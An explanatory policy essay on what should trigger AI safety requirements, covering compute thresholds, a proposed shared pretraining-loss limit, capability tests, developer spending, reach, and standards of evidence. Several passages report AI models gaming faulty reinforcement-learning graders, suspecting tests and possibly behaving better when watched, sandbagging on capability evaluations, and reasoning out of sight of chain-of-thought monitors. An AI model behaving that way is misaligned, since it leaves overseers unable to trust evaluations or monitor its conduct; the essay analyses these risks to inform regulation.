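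Anthropic's duties in California depend largely on whether its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If they were, Anthropic counts as a large frontier developer and must publish a framework, plus a transparency report for each model above that threshold. A model below the threshold would need no such report, even if it advanced the frontier. If Anthropic had never started a training run above the threshold, none of these duties would apply, even though its annual revenue of about $65 billion is 130 times the amount in the revenue test.

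Counting compute differently is unlikely to bring many of Anthropic's other 2026 models above the threshold. Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, which California also counts. It is less clear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate training data, which the EU counts.

Outsiders can't settle such cases by estimating compute. Vladimir Nesov's revised estimates moved at least some Claude Opus 4 series models from above California's compute threshold to below it.

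## Other measures that could trigger safety requirements

A regulator that finds training compute too unreliable has four main alternatives: pretraining loss, tested capabilities, the developer's size or spending, and how widely the model is used. An ideal trigger would be known before training, easy for outsiders to check, hard to manipulate and closely related to harm. Each alternative falls short on at least one of these.

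| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Can developers manipulate it? | How closely does it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Only with access to company or cloud records | Yes, for example by distillation | Loosely |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Only with access to the model | Yes, at almost no cost | Loosely, and it misses reinforcement learning |
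| Tested capabilities | No | Yes, with access and enough time | Yes, by testing half-heartedly | Most closely |
| Developer's spending | Yes, roughly | Yes, through audited accounts | With some difficulty | Loosely |
| Reach | No | Mostly | With some difficulty | Closely for everyday harms, poorly for catastrophes |

### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki proposed "common limits" in November 2026, in the post that contained OpenAI's loss curve. Developers would agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a stated milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that look for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

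Loss is attractive because it sums up a wide range of abilities in a single number and doesn't hit a ceiling as easily as benchmark scores do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article from 机器之心, lists two more of Pachocki's reasons: loss might give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

Loss is also fairly directly connected to the milestone. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. A limit on loss therefore makes more sense for protecting monitoring than as a general measure of danger.

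Pachocki didn't give a number for the limit, but he expects transformative new abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the rate METR measured for 2026, or in almost a year and a half at the rate before 2026.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman supported the proposal, and METR's Ajeya Cotra called loss a natural metric to base limits on, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic gave the most detailed criticism.

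### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but a model with a high loss may still be capable.

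In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier did, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so that a year's worth would take about 23 months, or 16 to 34 months given the interval. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers, especially once a limit has made post-training and inference compute the only ways left to improve a model.

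Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate loss at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Developers usually make progressively smaller adjustments to the parameters toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from the format the model was trained on. Any of these changes would make the loss look worse without necessarily weakening the model after reinforcement learning. To get a low score on a capability index, by contrast, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

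Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, give an extreme example of manipulation in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A very capable model that never outputs the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one "Zebra" in the test text would make its loss infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a new tokenizer or training objective is harder to judge because a company might have good reasons for the change. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

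Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining may push companies toward riskier training. They could pretrain a smaller model and then use much more reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior the grader rewards. If the grader has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way to score them) and has linked faulty ones to some of its recent alignment incidents.

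Anthropic also published an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together, in which a lower score means less misaligned behavior. 机器之心 reports that scores fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being in a test. The audit also compares stronger and weaker pretrained models, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of heavier reinforcement learning.

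Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because models may do more of their reasoning without it appearing in what they write. Kaplan acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He expects monitors to improve along with the models, and on balance considers it more dangerous to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unlimited, though nobody has measured the two risks on the same scale.

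### One limit for several companies

In November, Anthropic's best internal model had a loss of 0.225, while OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732. The gap doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead, because the test data and tokenizers differ. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the effect of the tokenizer, but differences in training data would still matter.

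Larsen and colleagues worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, without being able to use them in a larger pretraining run. If methods improved sixfold in a year under the limit, a company could immediately train a model when the limit ended that would have taken six times as much compute a year earlier. A rival that stole the methods, or a company that broke the agreement, could make the same jump sooner.

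They still favor the proposal. A delay gives society more time, and the progress that builds up during the delay makes things worse only if its sudden release later does more harm than the delay did good. Nearly every other way of slowing AI also lets some kind of progress build up. They would favor the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. But they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

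The milestone may be harder to define than the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, points out that even if it is safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that. Without an agreed test, companies could argue about whether they had reached the milestone, just as they now argue about the metric.

### Tested capabilities

Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments worry about. To find out whether a model can break into company networks, for example, testers can build a network and see whether the model gets in. Anthropic already bases some decisions on capabilities, as with its CB-1 and CB-2 levels for chemical and biological risk. A law could similarly require stronger security for any model that completes a particular hacking exercise, whatever its training compute.

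The main disadvantage is that test results come only after a model exists that could be stolen or misused. Testers can examine saved copies during training, but an ability may appear only in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make. A larger token budget raised the best models' time horizon in AISI's cyber tests from about 2 hours to 14, so a legal trigger set at 8 hours would have covered those models only under the larger budget. Testers can also miss an ability by making too few attempts. A model with a 30 percent chance of completing an exercise will fail five times in a row about one time in six. A law based on tests would therefore have to specify the token budget, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model, and someone would have to update these as agents improved.

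Kaplan's point that low capability scores are bad for business applies much less to dangerous abilities than to general ability. Few customers would pay more for a model that is good at designing pathogens, so a developer that tests for this half-heartedly would lose few sales and may avoid expensive duties. This is a reason to have outsiders do the testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Embedded evaluators are independent testers with much the same access to a company's systems as an employee, so they can examine unreleased models. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has also committed to the idea.

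### Models that suspect a test

Even a skilled outside tester may get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will break rules to finish a task.

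The 96 percent figure measures how often the model suspects a test, which may or may not change what it does. The figure's importance also depends on how often the model suspects a test during real work. For example, a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96 percent of tests and 90 percent of real tasks, it will behave only slightly better in tests than in real work. If it suspects one in only 5 percent of real tasks, it could behave well in nearly every test and badly in nearly all of its real work.

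A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability, because a model can't pretend to break into a network that it doesn't know how to enter. Success is therefore good evidence of an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, since the model may have held back (sandbagging). This makes capability tests better at showing that a model needs safeguards than at showing that it doesn't. Good behavior in a propensity test is also doubtful evidence, so a government can't rely on it to excuse a capable model from safeguards.

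### The size of the developer

Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks they have in mind come from how a company operates, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them before release. Governments already regulate banks and insurers as whole companies.

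Spending has some advantages over compute as a trigger. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, and accountants can check what it spent. The total includes experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, whichever model they contribute to. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any training run. Such a company would probably still spend a lot on research, so a spending trigger would cover it. It would also cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which escapes the heavier duties in California's law.

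The expert report for California's governor counters that a small company can build a very influential model. A small team might cheaply fine-tune a free open-weight model for hacking, and no plausible spending trigger would apply. A spending trigger would also cover companies that pose little danger, such as a large retailer that spends heavily on AI to forecast demand. Two models from the same company can also present very different risks, so the developer's size doesn't help a regulator decide which model to test first.

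Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more specific company-level measure, the share of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities research. The company would log the chip-hours and purpose of every job on its chips and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute normally and 20 percent under a slowdown. They designed the measure to verify a slowdown, but a law could also use it to identify companies that are pushing the frontier. A limit on loss would allow research to build up, but this measure would restrict that research because it counts experiments. Classifying the jobs is difficult because a company could describe capabilities research as safety work. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

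### Reach and use

A government could also wait until a model is in use, then base requirements on how many people use it or what they use it for. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and platforms have to publish their user numbers every six months. The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that apply to uses such as screening job applicants, regardless of how much compute a model took to train.

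Reach measures how many people are exposed to a model, so it works well for harms that grow with the number of users. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million will harm about 100 people if it has 100 million users and probably nobody if it has 10,000. Reach is a much weaker guide to the risk of a catastrophe, which may take only one skilled attacker.

Reach also misses models that a company keeps for itself. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. The internal model had no outside users, but it was the one a thief would most want and the most useful for building stronger AI. Reach is hard to measure for open-weight models because a website can count downloads, but nobody can count the people who use the copies.

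When safety requirements depend on how an AI system is used, the people responsible know what could go wrong. For example, an employer can check whether its hiring software treats applicants fairly. But such rules don't reach people who hide what they are doing, such as someone planning a cyberattack.

### Combining triggers

Lawmakers who use two triggers can require safeguards when a model meets both or when it meets either. Requiring both spares more harmless models than accepting either, but it also misses more dangerous ones.

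In a hypothetical group of 200 new models, 8 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 36 models, including 4 of the dangerous ones. A spending trigger covers another 20, including the other 4 dangerous models, which large companies trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold. Capability tests flag three-quarters of the dangerous models they are used on and one in eight of the harmless ones. The table shows the errors under four possible rules for imposing expensive safeguards.

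| Rule | Models tested | Harmless models given safeguards | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 32 | 4 |
| Tests on every model | 200 | 24 | 2 |
| Compute, then tests | 36 | 4 | 5 |
| Compute or spending, then tests | 56 | 6 | 2 |

Adding tests to the compute threshold means 28 fewer harmless models need safeguards, but one more dangerous model goes without them because the tests are imperfect. Adding the spending trigger means the 4 dangerous models that used little compute are also tested, and the tests identify 3 of them. This trigger requires testing 20 more models and puts safeguards on 2 more harmless ones. The final rule misses no more dangerous models than testing all 200 would, with about a quarter of the testing.

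The numbers are invented, and the result depends on who builds the dangerous models. If small companies had built the 4 low-compute ones, the spending trigger would catch none of them. A regulator would then need a lower compute threshold or the power to designate individual models, which the European Commission has. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, according to 机器之心. That would require testing more models, but it would still miss a fine-tuned open-weight model if the law didn't count the compute used to train the original.

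Different measures can also be wrong for the same reason. For example, a second test adds little if a model recognizes both tests and performs below its ability on each. Compute and spending avoid this problem because a model's behavior can't affect them.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would cover the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, and the evasion tests would address Pachocki's concern about monitoring more directly than loss does. Kaplan would pair these measures with embedded evaluators and a waiting period proposed by Amodei, during which a company would not use a new frontier model to develop more capable AI. The waiting period would partly make up for how late capability tests come,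 because evaluators could finish their work before the company put the model to its most consequential internal use. It would not protect the model from theft in the meantime, so the company would still have to secure its computers before training began, based on planned compute or spending alone.

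## How much evidence should come before a safety requirement

A rule that makes a company secure its computers before it trains a model relies on a prediction about what the model will be able to do. If the model turns out not to be dangerous, the company has paid for unnecessary protection. But if a government waits until testers find a dangerous ability, a thief may already have the model.

The International AI Safety Report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Rules adopted early, on limited evidence, may prove useless or needlessly costly, but waiting for stronger evidence may let harm happen before society has any protection. A group of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the first edition of the report. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, considers it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy.

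### Three standards of evidence

A government can wait until people have been hurt before it imposes a safety requirement. The US did this with drugs. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. This standard appeals most to people who distrust predictions about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against drastic restrictions based on speculative risks and would rather make society more resilient, though they don't insist on waiting for observed harm.

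The next standard is demonstrated capability, which is met when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has misused it. Heim and Koessler would base safeguards on this standard. Anthropic also based the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, on it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

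The remaining standard is forecast capability, under which a government acts on what models will probably be able to do. The EU's compute threshold works this way, since it applies to planned training runs. Amodei also relies on a forecast when he asks for legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems would build ever better successors, because nobody has yet seen that process run in full.

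For a model that could help design a pathogen, observed harm would mean an outbreak. Demonstrated capability would mean a test in which the model produced a workable design. Forecast capability would mean a trend suggesting that the next model would produce one. Each successive standard gives more warning but is more likely to raise a false alarm.

### The argument for waiting

The case for holding out for stronger evidence has five premises.

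1. Safety requirements are costly, and the costs include useful products that arrive late or never.
2. Present evidence can't show which models will cause serious harm.
3. Better evidence will arrive if the government waits.
4. Any harm in the meantime will be small enough to bear or repair.
5. A premature rule is hard to remove.

Therefore the government should wait.

Safety requirements do impose burdens, but these vary enormously. Sending existing test results to a regulator takes a company some staff time, whereas a ban on a training run could cost the company billions and deprive the public of a new medicine.

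The premise about present evidence is also largely right. Nobody can infer a model's dangerous abilities from its training compute, and there are no data on AI catastrophes. But this uncertainty doesn't make the danger small or distant. Forecasters have mostly expected abilities to arrive later than they did, so a government that waits for reliable forecasts may get them after the ability has arrived.

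Harm that occurs while regulators wait for more evidence is more bearable if a company can stop and remedy it. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad tax advice and compensate the people it misled, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Bommasani and colleagues warn in their report for California that early choices can shape a technology for decades, as they did with the internet. They mean choices about design as well as policy, so a bad rule can be hard to remove, but insecure ways of building AI can also become entrenched while a government waits. A legislature can reduce the risk of a bad rule lasting by giving it an expiry date.

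The argument for waiting depends on better evidence arriving. If the government waits a year and learns nothing, it will face the same decision with a year less to prepare.

### When a high bar keeps evidence out

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments can't simply wait for better evidence. They consider evidence irreplaceable in policymaking, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. The companies that build AI hold much of the evidence about it. If a government requires proof of danger before it requires disclosure, and the proof is in records that only disclosure would reveal, it may never get either.

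They therefore argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They set out 15 regulatory goals for doing this, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all adopt substantially more of them.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's debate with those over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped delay action and protect industries. The comparison is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is imperfect. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so tobacco companies were disputing strong existing evidence. The evidence about AI catastrophes is much thinner, and people who ask for more may be sincere. The argument about disclosure doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

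Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

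More information isn't always better, though. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence that US agencies receive in public comments on AI policy. It discusses the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. The study distinguishes issue advocates, whose evidence narrows the options toward a policy they favor, from honest brokers, whose evidence widens the options. A company that answers a disclosure rule with 2,000 pages of its own choosing acts as an issue advocate. A rule that requires a few specific figures in a standard format gives the company less room to do this.

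### What should count as evidence

Evidence-based policy in medicine often prioritizes randomized trials. Bommasani and colleagues think the science of AI evaluation is too immature for that standard, so they define evidence more broadly, as systematic analysis that considers emerging science and the wider context. This includes observed harms, models, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with historical cases. Under this definition, a government could use a simulated attack on a hospital network as evidence before a real attack had occurred.

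A definition this broad needs a test of quality, or it would count any company's hopeful extrapolation as evidence. Bommasani's own paper defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, which can be theory, evaluations, simulations or the study of models in use. By this test, a forecast isn't worse than an experiment merely because it concerns the future, but it fails if its data and method are secret, even if it later comes true.

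Governments also need to know how far experts agree. Public health officials use a scoring system called GRADE to rate the strength of evidence, and climate policy has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Bommasani found no comparable process for forming a consensus on AI, and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, develop one. IPCC authors try to reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they can't, they publish dissenting comments and report the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66 percent.

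An AI panel could use the same terms to tell a government how likely it is that models above a given amount of compute can break into a defended network. It would have to work much faster than the IPCC, which has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, because the best AI models can change several times a year.

### A worked example

The decision also depends on how large the harm might be, whether it could be repaired, and what the government could learn by waiting. Suppose a new class of models has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and safeguards costing €5 billion would prevent any disaster. If the models are dangerous and the government waits a year to require the safeguards, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster during that year.

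If the year's research settles whether the models are dangerous, the government pays for safeguards only if they are, at an expected cost of €0.5 billion. If the research settles nothing, the government requires the safeguards anyway, a year late. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

10% × 20% × lasting damage + expected cost of later safeguards

All the figures are invented.

| Damage from a disaster | Share that can be repaired | Does the year settle the question? | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
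|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | None | Yes | €2.5 billion | €5 billion | Wait |
| €1,000 billion | None | Yes | €20.5 billion | €5 billion | Act now |
| €1,000 billion | 90% | Yes | €2.5 billion | €5 billion | Wait |
| €100 billion | None | No | €7 billion | €5 billion | Act now |

If the disaster would be ten times larger, acting now is better than waiting, but if 90 percent of that larger damage could be repaired, waiting is again the better choice. For the smaller disaster, the choice depends on whether waiting a year would provide any new evidence.

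By the same arithmetic, when research will settle the question and the damage would be €100 billion, a government should act at once only if the chance that the models are dangerous is above 20 percent. When the damage would be €1,000 billion and permanent, a chance of about 2.4 percent is enough. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the rule because they have different disasters in mind.

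The last row also shows the value of information. Suppose a disclosure rule costing €50 million would make the year's research conclusive. The government could then wait at an expected cost of €2.55 billion, about half the cost of acting at once. If the disclosures might not settle the question, waiting is still cheaper if the chance that they will is above 46 percent. Otherwise, the government should require the safeguards now and collect the information as well.

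The example favors early action by assuming that the safeguards work and do no lasting damage. A rule that delayed a medical treatment could cause deaths, which are also irreversible. Anyone can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, so a government should ask for the reasons behind both the 10 percent and the €1,000 billion.

### Requirements that tolerate uncertainty

Some requirements are worthwhile even if training compute is a poor guide to harm, because their main product is information. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several of them:

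- **Disclosure.** A company reports how it trains, tests and protects its models. If a model above the compute threshold proves harmless, the reports help the government to see that the threshold is too low.
- **Incident reports.** These can reveal harms that nobody predicted, including harms from small models that their developers had thought safe.
- **Outside access.** Independent testers check a company's claims. Bommasani and colleagues want a legal "safe harbor" for them, so that a company can't sue a researcher for testing its model in good faith.
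- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees may know of a danger that appears in no report, and need to be able to describe it without losing their jobs.

Each of these has drawbacks. A detailed report can help a rival catch up or show an attacker where a company's defenses are weak. A government can limit both problems by collecting the most sensitive information confidentially, but the public then has to trust the government's interpretation of it.

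Outside evaluators may also see evidence that they cannot publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. A law could guarantee that right to every outside evaluator and give a regulator the unredacted version.

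Bans, licenses and limits on training need firmer evidence. If the link from compute to harm is weak, these rules stop harmless models, and the lost benefits are hard to count. A license also favors companies that can pay lawyers and wait for approval. Before adopting such a rule, a government should have good reason to think that the danger is close, that the damage would be severe and hard to repair, that the rule would reduce it, and that milder measures would not be enough. If the forecast is good enough, the government doesn't need to wait for a disaster, or even for a finished model that could cause one.

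Security for a model's parameters falls between the two groups. It costs far more than a report, but a company can relax it if tests find nothing dangerous, and no one can undo a theft. A government could reasonably require security on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

Of Amodei's five principles for legislation, three mainly produce evidence (risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) and two restrict what companies may do (speed limits and pacing). Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is accelerating so fast that transparency alone is no longer enough, and that governments need to play a larger part. This is a serious argument from a company with unusually good data, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which limits a government chooses.

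Voluntary steps need less evidence than laws. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. If the pause proves unnecessary, Anthropic bears most of the cost, and it can end the pause when it likes. A law imposing the same pause on every developer would spread the cost much more widely and be harder to reverse.

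### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has already applied the forecast standard to itself. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, concerns AI systems that automate AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026), describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. AI must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

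The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. On November 10, 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, as quoted by Zinner, Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the assessment was about an existing model, while the announcement was about where research is heading.

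A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show the results of finished research. By the time scores reveal a faster trend, research has been faster for months. Zinner traces how Anthropic's filings came to acknowledge this lag. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

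Past acceleration has been difficult to measure. Anthropic's August Risk Report put it at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. A factor of 1.97 is 1.5 percent below 2, too small a gap to matter when the measurement is this uncertain.

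METR could examine the data behind that estimate, but the public can't do the same for the November decision. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Zinner adds that the filing doesn't identify those models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when it expects it. This evidence comes from the people best placed to know, but it isn't yet rigorous by Bommasani's definition because others can't replicate it. Companies also have legal reasons to warn investors about risks in a prospectus, which may have encouraged caution.

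Meeting the threshold leads to fairly mild measures. Zinner describes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, do more security research and test models' alignment more systematically. These are sensible precautions even if the forecast is wrong. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. A government that wanted to make those recommendations compulsory would need to see the forecasts.

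A company can also change its own standard. Anthropic, for example, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous Risk Report. Better evidence may justify revising a definition, but if the threshold were set in law, the company would have to give its reasons to someone else before changing it.

### Data that would narrow the uncertainty

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements that every leading developer could publish. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) lists them as the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute among different kinds of work. Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify.

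These measurements would show how fast AI is taking over its own development and how closely people oversee that work. If AI's share of research rose while human oversight fell, for example, a government would have a reason to act that didn't depend on any single model's training compute. The government would also need other data to learn how well compute predicts ability and harm.

The simplest evidence to collect is a record of each model's training compute and loss. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't give the compute behind each point. If every developer reported both figures, measured the same way, outsiders could estimate how quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. A regulator could collect the figures and publish only the trend.

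A government would also need results from models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, which developers could put through the same hacking and biology tests. The most useful results would include failures, the number of attempts, the token budget and a measure that changes before the score does, such as how well a model predicts an expert's solution. Comparing these results with the finished model's would show whether there are warning signs before dangerous abilities appear. If the results of small models kept failing to predict those of large ones, the case for securing every large model in advance would become stronger relative to the case for forecast-based rules.

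Finally, developers could register predictions before training. A developer would give a regulator a sealed forecast of the new model's loss and test scores, with a range for each, and the regulator would open it once testers had finished. This would prevent anyone from choosing the best-fitting curve afterward. If a developer gave 80 percent ranges for 20 results, about 16 should fall inside them. If only nine did, the developer would have been far too confident.

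For this check, a regulator would need forecasts for several models from each developer, because an unexpected advance can push all 20 results for one model out of range at once. The EU already accepts benchmark forecasts when a company disputes its model's classification, and it could use a record of sealed predictions to judge whose forecasts to trust.
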